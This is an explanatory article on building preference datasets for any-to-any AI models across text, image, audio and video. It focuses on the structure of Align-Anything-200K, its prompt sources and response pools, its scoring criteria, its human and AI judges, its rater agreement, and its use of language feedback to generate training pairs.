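# Building preference datasets for any-to-any models across text, image, audio and video

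## What a preference dataset across modalities contains

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons, each containing a request to an AI model, two responses, and a label marking which response a judge preferred. Developers use these datasets late in training, once a model can already produce plausible output, to steer it towards output that people want. The practice developed around text-only chatbots, and since late 2024 several research groups have extended it to models that also handle images, sound and video. The structure of an entry stays almost the same for these models, but entries are much harder to create.

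A modality is a kind of content: text, image, audio or video. An any-to-any model can take in and produce several modalities in combination. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2024) uses the term "all-modality" for the same thing, and other papers use "omni-modal". In a session recorded in Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), for example, a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, then for a box around the lighthouse, then for a video in which a drone flies towards it, and a single network handles all three requests.

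Released models only partly reach the ideal. Rho-1 works with text, images and video. Gemini Omni accepts all four modalities but launched with video as its only output, with image and audio output planned, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs and outputs of 43 openly documented models, none of which produces all four modalities.

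A combination pairs a set of input modalities with a set of output modalities. Papers abbreviate combinations with task codes, in which T, I, A and V stand for text, image, audio and video, and 2 means "to". Asking whether a photographed parking sign allows parking on a Sunday is TI2T, because the input is text and an image and the output is text. Generating a clip from the prompt "a paper boat drifts down a gutter in the rain" is T2V. In a TI2TI task, a user might send a photograph of a half-built bookshelf, ask "what next?", and receive a written instruction and a picture of the next stage. Four modalities allow 225 combinations in principle, since each side has 15 possible sets. The table gives the codes in two of the main collections, one from Ji and colleagues and one built to test reward models, from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

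| Code | Prompt | Response | Ji and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | text | text | yes | yes |
| TI2T | text and image | text | yes | yes |
| TV2T | text and video | text | yes | yes |
| TA2T | text and audio | text | yes | yes |
| T2I | text | image | yes | yes |
| T2V | text | video | yes | yes |
| T2A | text | audio | yes | yes |
| TI2TI | text and image | text and image | yes | no |
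| TI2I | text and image | edited image | no | yes |
| T23D | text | 3D object | no | yes |

The codes are coarse. "A" covers speech, music and background noise, and "V" doesn't indicate whether a clip lasts four seconds or four minutes, which greatly affects how long an annotator must spend watching it.

### One record, field by field

Jin and colleagues write a record as (x, y₁, y₂, c, p), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two candidate responses, c is a criterion, and p is the label giving the response that wins under that criterion. Every preference dataset contains the prompt, the responses and the label. Other fields are optional, and datasets differ mostly in which of them they include. The invented text-to-video (T2V) record below includes most of the optional fields.

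| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt x | everything the user supplied, attached files included | "A paper boat drifts down a gutter in the rain" |
| Response y₁ | output of one model | a clip with a steady, convincing boat and no rain |
| Response y₂ | output of another model, or a second attempt by the same one | a clip with boat, gutter and rain, in which the boat changes shape halfway |
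| Label | the preferred response | y₁ |
| Scores (optional) | a number per criterion for each response | follows the prompt: 1 against 3; consistent over time: 3 against 1 |
| Critique (optional) | a written account of strengths and faults | "y₁: the boat moves naturally, but the rain is missing" |
| Refinement (optional) | a written suggestion for improvement | "y₁: add rain and ripples, keep the boat's motion" |

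The scores in the example use Ji and colleagues' 0-to-3 scale and add up to 4 for each response, but the rater still had to choose one. Somebody who cares more about getting what they asked for would have picked y₂, and the preference label alone doesn't show this trade-off. Ji and colleagues make the same point about preference labels in general. One response may have better style while the other is more correct, and each added modality brings more qualities to weigh against each other. This is why they are interested in critiques and refinements, which together they call language feedback.

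Another solution is to record the criterion with each comparison. The winner is y₂ for "shows everything the prompt mentions" and y₁ for "looks physically continuous", so the dataset can contain the same pair twice with opposite labels and no contradiction.

Some collections also let the rater mark a tie. Jin and colleagues evaluate reward models both with and without that option. A tie is often the accurate label for two mediocre clips, but the standard training formula requires a winner and a loser, so it can't handle tied pairs.

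Some other preference formats can be converted into pairs, and others are used alongside them. An and colleagues list rankings of several outputs, numerical rewards, and critiques explaining a choice. A ranking of four responses, for example, converts into six pairs.

### How training uses the pair

A two-way label carries one bit at most. To turn many such bits into a training signal, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for the outcome of pairwise contests. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is

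$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If y₁ has a score of 2 and y₂ a score of 1, the probability that y₁ is preferred is e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. So the pairs cannot establish whether a clip with a score of 2 under one prompt is better than a paragraph with a score of 1 under another. And if every pair compares two clips or two texts, the dataset holds no direct evidence on whether the user would have preferred the paragraph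 to the clip, which matters each time an any-to-any model picks its own output modality.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice. If y₁ scores 2 and y₂ scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose y₁ and 1.31 if the judge chose y₂. A second stage, usually reinforcement learning, then trains the main model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to the original model.

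Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one, π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of its starting point. DPO gives every response y an implied score

$$s(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where β sets how strongly the starting point holds the model back. In effect the score of a response becomes the amount by which training has raised its probability. The loss for one pair is then −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), with σ the logistic function, which is the reward model's penalty with s in place of r. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

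The method Rafailov and colleagues propose works most naturally when both responses come from the model about to be trained. When the responses come from other models, they first train the reference model on the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch. Before training on a public dataset, it therefore helps to know its response pool, the list of models whose outputs it compares.

These formulas do not refer to text. Ji and colleagues call both reinforcement learning from a reward model and DPO "modality-agnostic", and in principle a clip can replace a sentence in either. In practice, DPO needs the probability of a whole response. Language models supply this word by word, but image and video generators based on diffusion (the gradual removal of noise) do not readily give it. An and colleagues cite Diffusion-DPO as one of the methods that apply preferences directly to such generators.

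### The work behind a label

Building one of these datasets means finding prompts, generating responses, judging them, and checking the judgments. Sound and video change each step.

Text prompts are plentiful, but a video prompt should ask for something that happens over time. "A red bicycle" is a poor test of a video generator, though it works for an image. Ji and colleagues took prompts from 24 existing datasets and used multimodal models to rewrite them, stressing movement for video and sound quality for audio. When the input includes audio or video, the prompt contains a media file, so the builder also needs to collect recordings and pair them with sensible questions.

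The builder also needs models to generate responses, and fewer models are available. For their test set, Jin and colleagues used images from 27 text-to-image models and clips from at most eight text-to-video models, but all the text-to-audio responses came from one model, Tango. Two sounds from the same model may well be more alike than two from different models, which makes it harder to choose between them. Generated clips are also short. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced 15-second clips for Google's model in November 2026.

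Judging takes place in real time. A rater can skim two paragraphs side by side and go back to a sentence, but has to play two sounds one after the other and compare the second with a memory of the first. Oddly, the longest viewing falls on tasks whose output is text. Two generated clips of 15 seconds take half a minute to watch. In the video-understanding task of Jin and colleagues the input videos run from 30 to 358 seconds and average 207, so a rater who watches the whole video spends about three and a half minutes before comparing the two written answers. (The audio clips in the corresponding sound task last about ten seconds.)

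Raters also need criteria that don't apply to text alone. For generated video, Ji and colleagues add temporal consistency (no sudden jumps between frames), content coherence and natural motion. For generated sound, they add smoothness over time, and for paired text and images, they ask whether the two agree. A model that judges in place of a person must be able to accept the modality as input. Jin and colleagues avoid this requirement for 3D objects by showing the model images of each object from several angles.

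Checking a preference label mostly means having another person judge the same pair, and for video, that person has to watch both clips in full. Builders also pay for labels they later discard. Jin and colleagues had three annotators label each item, then discarded 23% of items because the written criteria were invalid and another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

### Rater agreement

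The usual summary of that check is rater agreement, which is how often annotators who judge the same pair make the same choice. With two options, raters who choose at random agree 50% of the time, so 70% agreement is only two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Some papers report this corrected figure as Cohen's kappa, so 70% raw agreement can correspond to a kappa of 0.4. Chance agreement also depends on the set-up. It falls to 33% if there is a tie option and all three answers are equally popular, and rises to 68% if both raters pick the first response 80% of the time regardless of content.

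Careful raters often disagree when two responses are close in quality, so low agreement alone doesn't show that the raters were careless. In the Bradley-Terry example, 73% of judges would choose y₁. Two careful judges, drawn independently, would both choose y₁ in 53% of cases and both choose y₂ in 7%, so they would agree about 61% of the time. Dataset builders can raise agreement simply by comparing a strong model with a weak one. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because raters can make the same mistake. For example, if neither rater listened to the end of a recording, they may agree on the wrong answer.

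### What existed before late 2024

Until then, builders of any-to-any models had to collect preferences one combination of modalities at a time, mostly for text and images. For questions about pictures (TI2T), An and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF, which gathered human choices between answers, and RLHF-V, whose annotators marked the parts of an answer that the picture did not support. RLAIF-V replaced some of that human work with feedback from AI models. Generated pictures (T2I) had the most preference data. Ji and colleagues report 137,000 expert comparisons for ImageReward and 798,000 human comparisons for the second Human Preference Dataset. For video and audio, they name only three preference datasets, LLaVA-Hound, SafeSora and Audio-Alpaca, and describe other work as scarce.

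The picture-question datasets mostly reward answers that stay faithful to the image, while the picture-generation ones reward realism, composition and visual appeal. Even with more sound and video, combining these collections would have produced a dataset in which "better" meant different things for different tasks. Align-Anything-200K, which Ji and colleagues released at the end of 2024, was the first collection to span text, image, audio and video, and it used a shared set of criteria for all four.

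## Align-Anything-200K: prompts, responses and preference labels for eight tasks

Align-Anything-200K holds about 200,000 comparisons across eight tasks. Ji and colleagues, most of whom work at Peking University's Institute for AI, took prompts from existing datasets, put them to models of the time, and had people and AI models judge the results. The table lists each task with its prompt sources and the models that responded. The pair counts are the published percentages applied to a round 200,000, so they are approximate. (In model names, "7B" means seven billion parameters, a rough measure of size.)

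| Task | Share | Pairs | Prompt sources | Response pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI2T | 21.0% | 42,000 | RLHF-V, ShareGPT4V, ART500K, MovieNet, LLaVA-Instruct-150K | Llama 3.2-Vision-11B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, GPT-4o |
| TA2T | 16.4% | 32,800 | WavCaps, GigaSpeech, OpenAQA, MusicCaps | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio-7B |
| T2T | 16.2% | 32,400 | UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF, Evol-Instruct | UltraLM, WizardLM, Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B, Alpaca3-8B, LLaMA2-Chat (7B, 13B and 70B) |
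| T2I | 16.1% | 32,200 | HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic-v2, MS COCO, DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion v2-1, FLUX.1-schnell, Chameleon-7B |
| TI2TI | 14.5% | 29,000 | RLHF-V, LLaVA-Instruct-150K | Chameleon-7B |
| T2A | 6.1% | 12,200 | WavCaps, Audio-Alpaca, AudioCaps | AudioLDM 2-large, Tango 2, Stable Audio Open 1.0 |
| TV2T | 5.0% | 10,000 | BDD100K, Ego4D, NExTQA, Panda-70M, ShareGPT4Video | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL-7B |
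| T2V | 4.7% | 9,400 | VidProM, mixkit, ShareGPT4Video | CogVideoX-5B, CogVideo, Open-Sora, Pika |

Ji and colleagues give totals of 24 source datasets and 27 models, but their list, reproduced here, has 25 datasets and 26 models, counting the three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat as separate models.

The four tasks with text as their only output account for 59% of the pairs in Align-Anything-200K, while generated sound and video account for 11%, or about 21,600 pairs. Fewer than 20,000 pairs include video as input or output. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SafeSora*, collected 51,691 pairs for text-to-video alone, more than five times the T2V portion here. For text-to-image, the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports over 851,000 pairs in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Align-Anything-200K therefore adds little data where preference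 datasets already existed. It is more useful for its common way of judging responses across tasks, and for covering tasks such as TA2T and TI2TI, for which Ji and colleagues name no earlier preference dataset.

### Borrowed prompts, rewritten by models

DiffusionDB and VidProM are close to what users ask for, since they contain prompts that people typed into image and video generators. Other sources contain media without requests, such as driving footage (BDD100K), video from wearable cameras (Ego4D) and transcribed speech (GigaSpeech).

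Several sources, including UltraFeedback, RLHF-V, HPDv2 and Audio-Alpaca, are themselves preference datasets. Ji and colleagues reused their prompts and gathered new responses and labels, so a developer who merges Align-Anything-200K with the originals will have some requests twice, possibly in different wording. The reuse also complicates the image generation evaluation, which relies partly on HPS v2, a benchmark that grew out of HPDv2. Ji and colleagues describe no check that the training and test prompts are distinct.

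After collecting the material, Ji and colleagues screened the text, video and audio, but they don't report their screening rules or how much they threw out. Multimodal models then rewrote the prompts. For this step they cite GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, which also appear in the response pool. The finished prompts include ordinary questions and requests for media, as well as prompts that call for emotional expression, complex reasoning, or a choice of which modality to answer in.

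More demanding prompts aren't always better for comparing models. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues had seven language models write instructions for image, sound and video generators. With AudioLDM 2-large producing the sound, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 6.76 out of 10 for following the request and GPT-4o scored 6.64. With a smaller AudioLDM model, their scores fell to 4.93 and 5.02, while the score for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a much weaker language model, rose from 4.73 to 5.31. Ji and colleagues explain that the two stronger language models wrote more detailed instructions, often specifying the order of events, and that weak generators couldn't follow them.

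The same thing could easily happen in the dataset. If a rewritten prompt asks for a sequence that no video model in the pool can produce, the judge has to choose between two failed clips. The label is still usable for training, but it is weak evidence about the quality the rewrite was supposed to test.

### Small and ageing response pools

A model can learn from a preference label only about differences between the paired responses, so the variety of responses matters. The eight T2T models allow 28 pairings of different models. TI2T, T2I and T2V each have four models and six pairings, T2A has three models and three pairings, and TV2T and TA2T each have two models and one pairing. TI2TI has only Chameleon-7B, so all of its roughly 29,000 comparisons are between two responses from that model. TV2T, TA2T and TI2TI together make up 36% of the dataset.

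Chameleon was an awkward choice because its developers had not released the weights that let it generate images. Ji and colleagues restored the ability by training it on the LAION-Art dataset. In 2024, few other open models could produce text and images together.

Pairs in which Chameleon generated both responses are a good fit for training Chameleon itself with DPO, but they poorly represent what other models can get right or wrong. If Chameleon always garbled lettering in its pictures, for example, both responses to a request for a labelled diagram would have garbled labels, and no pair would include a preferred response with legible lettering. A reward model trained on TI2TI alone would then have no direct evidence that legibility matters.

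Tasks whose responses come from only two models have a different weakness. In TV2T, the two are Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, and a 7B open model. If Gemini's answer won 85% of the time (the real figure is unpublished), a reward model could predict 85% of the labels by recognising Gemini's writing style, without using the video. That wouldn't help it compare two answers from a third model. Including pairs where both answers come from the same model would make this shortcut less reliable, but Ji and colleagues don't say how they formed the pairs in these tasks.

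The training results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Ji and colleagues trained models on the plain preference labels using DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that relies on a reward model. For questions about pictures (TI2T), PPO raised benchmark scores by 3% to 16%. In the tasks with the smallest pools, PPO lowered the TI2TI score by 17% and the TA2T score by 2%, and barely changed the TV2T score. DPO improved all three by about 1% or less.

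Other explanations are possible. Each of these tasks used a different benchmark and a different starting model, and Qwen2-Audio had already gone through preference training, which may have left less room for improvement. T2I improved by only about 1.5% on HPS v2 even though its pool has four models. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same number of pairs from narrow and wide pools. There is even less evidence for T2A and T2V, because Ji and colleagues report no training on those pairs.

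The model pools are also dated. Every model in the table is from 2024 or earlier, and much of the text pool was already old when the dataset appeared, since LLaMA2-Chat and the original Alpaca came out in 2023. This matters because a reward model learns from the particular mistakes in its training pairs. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* notes that fine-tuning changes a generator's outputs, so the reward model has to generalise to outputs that differ from those it learned from. The difference is larger when labels on 2024 outputs are used to train a 2026 model.

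If most losing video clips in the pool lost because objects changed shape between frames, a reward model trained on them will get good at detecting changes of shape. This won't help it compare two newer clips in which every object holds its shape but one shows events in the wrong order. The old labels are still correct for the old clips, but developers no longer need to choose between clips on that basis very often.

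The prompts and criteria should stay useful longer than the responses, since neither depends on a particular model. A developer could run the same prompts through newer models and collect only new responses and judgments. TI2TI no longer has to rely on Chameleon. *AR-Omni* (2026), for example, presents a 7B model that takes in and produces text, speech and images.

### Ten criteria and a four-point scale

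Judges score each response from 0 to 3 on every criterion that applies to the task and give a reason for each score. Three criteria apply to every task, and Ji and colleagues add others depending on the modality.

| Criterion | What the judge considers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | whether the response matches the request and its attached media | all |
| Rule conformity | whether it respects logic, physics and other relevant rules | all |
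| Information richness | how thorough and detailed it is | all |
| Clarity | whether the text is coherent, grammatical and easy to understand | T2T, TI2T, TV2T, TA2T, TI2TI |
| Aesthetics | how good it looks or sounds | T2I, TI2TI, T2A, T2V |
| Cross-modal consistency | whether text and image agree in content, style and message | TI2TI |
| Audio consistency | whether the sound flows without abrupt changes | T2A |
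| Temporal consistency | whether one frame leads smoothly to the next | T2V |
| Content coherence | whether the parts of the video make sense together | T2V |
| Motion naturalness | whether people and objects move realistically | T2V |

A written answer to a question about a picture gets four scores under this scheme, and a generated clip gets seven.

An invented example illustrates how a T2V comparison is made. The source prompt is "a potter making a vase, close up". A model rewrites it to describe a sequence of actions: "Close-up of a potter's hands at a spinning wheel. A thumb presses into a lump of wet clay and opens it into a bowl, then both hands draw the walls up into a narrow vase." Two of the four video models each generate a clip. In clip 1, the clay rises smoothly into a vase, but the thumb never opens it into a bowl. Clip 2 includes every action, but the clay jumps from lump to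 bowl between two frames and visibly gains volume. A judge might score the clips as follows.

| Criterion | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 2 | 3 | clip 1 leaves out a step |
| Rule conformity | 2 | 1 | the clay in clip 2 gains volume |
| Information richness | 2 | 2 | similar detail |
| Aesthetics | 3 | 2 | clip 1 has better lighting and texture |
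| Temporal consistency | 3 | 1 | clip 2 jumps between frames |
| Content coherence | 2 | 2 | both keep to one scene |
| Motion naturalness | 2 | 1 | the clay in clip 2 moves without being pushed |
| **Total** | **16** | **12** | |

Clip 1 has the higher total, so we assume the judge prefers it and the label is 1. The clips tie at 6 points each on the three shared criteria, so the difference in their totals comes from the criteria for visual output and video. A single fault, the jump from lump to bowl, lowers clip 2's score in several rows. This could be seen as double counting or as a fair measure of how badly a jump spoils a clip.

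The example adds up the points only as an illustration, since Ji and colleagues publish no formula for turning scores into an overall preference. A developer who wants a model that follows instructions closely can use the separate prompt-adherence scores to build different pairs from the same clips.

Standard training discards that information. For example, the code for TI2T records in align-anything, the group's training software, reads the question, the image, the two responses and a field called "overall_response", which gives the number of the better response, 1 or 2. If the field holds any other number, the software skips the record. The code does not use the scores, the reasons or the written critiques that accompany each response.

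The criteria also lack a separate score for factual accuracy on tasks where the model answers a question about a recording or a picture. An answer that mistakes a cello for a violin presumably loses points for prompt adherence, which includes relevance to the attached media, but it could make up those points with a long, clear and detailed description of the violin.

There is no criterion for harmlessness either, although one of the T2T prompt sources is a safety dataset. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their safety labels cover 19 categories of harm at three levels of severity. If one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, prompt adherence alone favours the one that complies. Perhaps the screening removed such prompts, or the judges had further instructions about them. The published criteria don't make this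 clear, so anyone training a chatbot on the T2T portion should check how it treats refusals.

### People and models as judges

Ji and colleagues describe the collection as human preference data, annotated jointly by people and AI. GPT-4o assists with text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro assists with audio and video. The researchers chose these two models as the best multimodal annotators then available. People and models both contribute to the preference judgments and the written feedback, but how they divide the work is unclear. The description would fit a person scoring every pair with a model's suggestion on screen, or a model scoring everything while people check a sample.

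The second is more plausible given the amount of work involved. Weighted by each task's share of the dataset, a comparison involves about 4.5 criteria on average. With two responses per comparison, the whole dataset needs about 1.8 million scores, each with a reason. Split evenly among the team's 45 annotators, that is 40,000 scores each. At one minute per score, this would take each annotator more than 16 weeks of full-time work, not counting the time to write critiques. It seems more likely that models drafted most of the scores and reasons, though a determined team could have done the work by hand. SafeSora is clearer on this point because Dai and colleagues state that humans labelled its preference pairs.

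The dataset relies heavily on model judges, which matched people better on some tasks than on others. Ji and colleagues sampled 100 pairs per task, had ten annotators compare them, and checked the AI judgments against the results. They concluded that AI can partly replace human judgment and does well on certain modality-specific tasks, but that it agrees with people less once a task goes beyond text. People also agreed with one another less often on those tasks. The labels are therefore probably least dependable for the modalities that were the reason for building the dataset.

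Both AI judges also generated some of the responses, GPT-4o for TI2T and Gemini 1.5 Pro for TV2T and TA2T. These three tasks contain 42% of all pairs. A judge may well favour answers that resemble its own, and models trained on its labels would then learn to imitate its style. The risk is greatest in TV2T and TA2T, where Gemini is compared with only one other model. Ji and colleagues report no test for this bias and no win rates by model. A developer could check for it by having people relabel a few hundred Gemini-against-Qwen pairs with the model names hidden, then comparing how often Gemini wins under each set of labels.

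Ji and colleagues describe their 45 annotators as experienced but say the team lacks diversity, which may make its preferences unrepresentative. They plan to recruit a more varied group through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The lack of diversity matters more for aesthetic criteria than for nearly factual ones, such as whether a clip jumps between frames, which almost any careful viewer could judge. Opinions on whether a picture is beautiful or a piece of music pleasant vary more with taste and background, and aesthetics is a criterion in four tasks that together contain 41% of the pairs.

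### What has been released

Less data was available to download than the dataset's name suggests. In early 2025, Ji and colleagues listed about 85,600 rows in the main align-anything dataset on Hugging Face, last updated on 23 December 2024. If each row is one comparison, that is 43% of the announced 200,000. The listing doesn't break the total down by task, so the public rows may not follow the percentages in the first table. T2V, for example, could be complete or could have far fewer than 9,400 pairs.

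The project's code repository contains no explanation for the difference. Its news log lists software updates, tutorials and other datasets up to April 2025, but has no entry for a release of the preference data. More rows may have appeared since then. Developers who need data for a particular task should count the rows for that task before relying on the published shares.

Three instruction datasets in the Hugging Face collection are easy to confuse with the missing pairs, but they are separate from the preference data. Two are named Align-Anything-Instruction-100K, one in English and one in Chinese, with 105,000 rows each. The third covers questions about images and has 103,000 rows.

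The announced licence for the preference data is CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The software is under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can use the code commercially but would need other data for training. Ji and colleagues say the dataset is an ongoing effort that they aim to expand to millions of entries.

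## Align-Anything's written critiques and whether they improve the labels

Every response in Align-Anything-200K comes with a critique and a refinement as well as scores. Ji and colleagues added the critiques and refinements because annotators disagreed more often on tasks that went beyond text. If one audio clip has a hiss and another lacks the footsteps described in the prompt, two raters can hear the same faults and still choose different clips. A written critique based on set criteria gives them a common basis for choosing. Critiques also work for every modality, since a sentence can describe a flaw in an image as easily as one in a recording.

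*DRESS* (2024) had already divided feedback into critique and refinement, for answers to questions about images. Language models wrote the feedback in that project, using detailed annotations of each picture. Ji and colleagues' dataset extends the idea to eight tasks, with people writing some of the text. (In the later Omni-Preference collection, models write all the reasons.)

### How annotators write the feedback

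Annotators work on one response at a time. They decide what the critique should cover, write it, suggest refinements, and combine the critique and refinements into one piece of guidance. For example, an invented text-to-image prompt might ask for "a red kettle on a blue stove, steam drifting towards an open window". The model returns a well-lit red kettle on a white stove, with the steam rising straight up and the window shut.

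| Step | What the annotator might write |
|---|---|
| Set the scope | Objects, colours, the state of the window, the direction of the steam, the lighting |
| Criticise | "The kettle is the right colour and the light on the metal is convincing. The stove is white, the window is shut and the steam goes straight up." |
| Suggest a refinement | "Make the stove blue, open the window and bend the steam towards it." |
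| Merge | "Keep the kettle and its lighting, which work well. Change the stove from white to blue, open the window, and let the steam drift towards it." |

The other picture in the pair gets its own critique. Suppose that picture has the blue stove and the open window, but the kettle's handle merges into the spout. Both critiques can be accurate and complete without settling which picture is better, so the rater still has to decide how much the malformed handle matters.

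### Agreement with and without feedback

To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs from each task and reported how consistent the preferences were with and without language feedback. The last two columns of the table show a single rater's accuracy, estimated from this agreement with a simple model explained below.

| Task | Agreement without feedback | Agreement with feedback | Change (points) | Implied accuracy without | Implied accuracy with |
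|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 73.2% | 74.1% | +0.9 | 84% | 85% |
| TI2T | 62.5% | 70.5% | +8.0 | 75% | 82% |
| T2I | 63.2% | 69.2% | +6.0 | 76% | 81% |
| TI2TI | 62.7% | 68.3% | +5.6 | 75% | 80% |
| TV2T | 62.1% | 67.2% | +5.1 | 75% | 79% |
| T2V | 60.8% | 65.8% | +5.0 | 73% | 78% |
| TA2T | 61.8% | 68.6% | +6.8 | 74% | 80% |
| T2A | 58.7% | 64.3% | +5.6 | 71% | 77% |

The conversion assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

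$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

For T2A, 58.7% agreement gives p ≈ 0.71, so a single rater would mislabel about 29 pairs in 100, compared with 16 for T2T. The T2A labels are more accurate than the 58.7% agreement rate because two raters disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three unaided raters would get a T2A pair right about 79% of the time, slightly more often than one rater with feedback.

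These accuracies are probably too high, because pairs differ in difficulty. If raters were guessing on half of the sound pairs, agreement on the other half would have to be 67.4% to produce the same average, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%. The average accuracy over all pairs would then be 65%, not 71%. Some of the guessed pairs may have no correct answer.

The tiny gain for T2T fits other evidence about text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyzes the text dataset HelpSteer3 and finds that binary preferences already carry most of the information needed to recover the raters' overall preference, and that written feedback adds little. The written feedback is more useful for explaining why annotators disagree.

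Outside text, the largest gains in agreement are for questions about images and audio recordings, where many errors can be checked against the source. *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (Yu, Lin and colleagues) found that critiques help language models most on tasks with low uncertainty, and refinements on tasks with medium uncertainty. The gains fit that pattern only loosely, since answers to questions about video are just as checkable, yet agreement on them rose by only 5.1 points.

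Each agreement figure also has a margin, which Ji and colleagues don't define. The T2T gain of 0.9 points is smaller than its margins of 2.1 and 1.2, so it may be noise. The other seven gains are all in the same direction and are harder to attribute to chance. The margins shrink with feedback in every task (from 7.7 to 2.1 for TI2TI, for example), so the judgments became more uniform, whatever the margin measures.

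### Agreement when raters share a critique

More uniform judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. The formula only works if raters judge independently, and raters who have read the same critiques no longer do. They can easily tell which response got the better critique and choose it.

Critiques could raise agreement between raters without making their labels more accurate. Suppose T2A raters pick the better sound 71% of the time on their own, but each simply follows the critiques on 37% of pairs, and the critiques also favour the better sound 71% of the time. Agreement rises from 58.7% to 64.3%, which is the whole reported gain, while accuracy stays at 71%. If the critiques are instead no better than chance and each rater follows them on 49% of pairs, agreement still reaches 64.3%, but accuracy falls to 61%.

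Whether this happened depends on what the raters saw, which Ji and colleagues don't report. If each rater wrote a critique before choosing, the judgments stayed independent, and the higher agreement is good evidence that writing critiques makes people look and listen more carefully. If all ten read the same finished feedback, we can't tell from the figures whether they judged better or just followed what they read. The account of the main annotation doesn't resolve this, because raters there explain their scores after giving them, while the language feedback comes from both people and AI models. It's also unclear whether the same raters judged the same pairs twice. If they did, practice could have raised the second set of figures.

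It is also unclear how the agreement figures were calculated. They may be the average agreement between pairs of raters. They can't be the share of raters who sided with the majority, because that would average about 62% even if ten raters chose at random, and the T2A figure is clearly lower. Another possibility is that they measure agreement between people and AI judges, since Ji and colleagues' check of the AI judges used the same set-up. In that case, feedback partly written by the AI could have pulled people towards the AI's choice.

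So the agreement test shows that the feedback made judgments more alike. It gives no direct measure of how many labels became correct.

### Learning from language feedback

The feedback has a second use that doesn't depend on the original labels. Ji and colleagues use it to create new preference pairs, in a procedure they call learning from language feedback (LLF):

1. They train a copy of the initial model to write feedback. It sees a prompt x and a response y, and learns to reproduce the annotated feedback c by minimising −log P(c | x, y).
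2. The initial model answers a prompt.
3. The feedback model writes feedback on that answer.
4. The initial model answers again, this time with the suggested refinement added to the prompt.
5. The new answer becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one. The pair then goes into DPO, or into training a reward model for PPO.

In the kettle example, the feedback would be to make the stove blue and open the window, and the initial model would then generate a second picture. The published formula for step 4 gives that model the prompt and the feedback but not its first answer, so it starts from scratch and may fix the stove but lose the convincing light on the metal. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (2025) edits the first image instead. A vision-language model turns its critique into editing instructions, and a separate model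 applies them. This should leave more of the picture unchanged, so that the pair differs mainly in the criticised details.

A separate editor may also be the only way to apply the idea to the hardest tasks. LLF needs a model that can understand written feedback and then regenerate the output. The audio and video generators don't understand language well enough to do this, so Align-Anything tested LLF on five tasks and left out T2A and T2V, the two with the lowest rater agreement.

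### How good the new pairs are

Ji and colleagues describe no check that the second answer is better than the first before the pair enters training, but one of their experiments gives an idea of how often it is. Models revised answers to held-out prompts, once with feedback from the trained feedback model and once with feedback from the untrained initial model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the revised answers against the originals.

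| Source of the feedback | TI2T | TA2T | TV2T | T2I | TI2TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained initial model | 44.8% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 33.4% | 41.8% |
| Trained feedback model | 57.8% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 56.9% | 67.2% |

*Share of comparisons won by the revised answer*

The revision won less than half the time in all five tasks with feedback from the untrained model, and more than half the time in all five with feedback from the trained model. This is the best evidence that the annotated feedback contains something useful, since the untrained model couldn't supply it alone. However, the two AI models that judged the answers also helped write the feedback in the dataset, so they may prefer answers that follow the kind of advice they would give.

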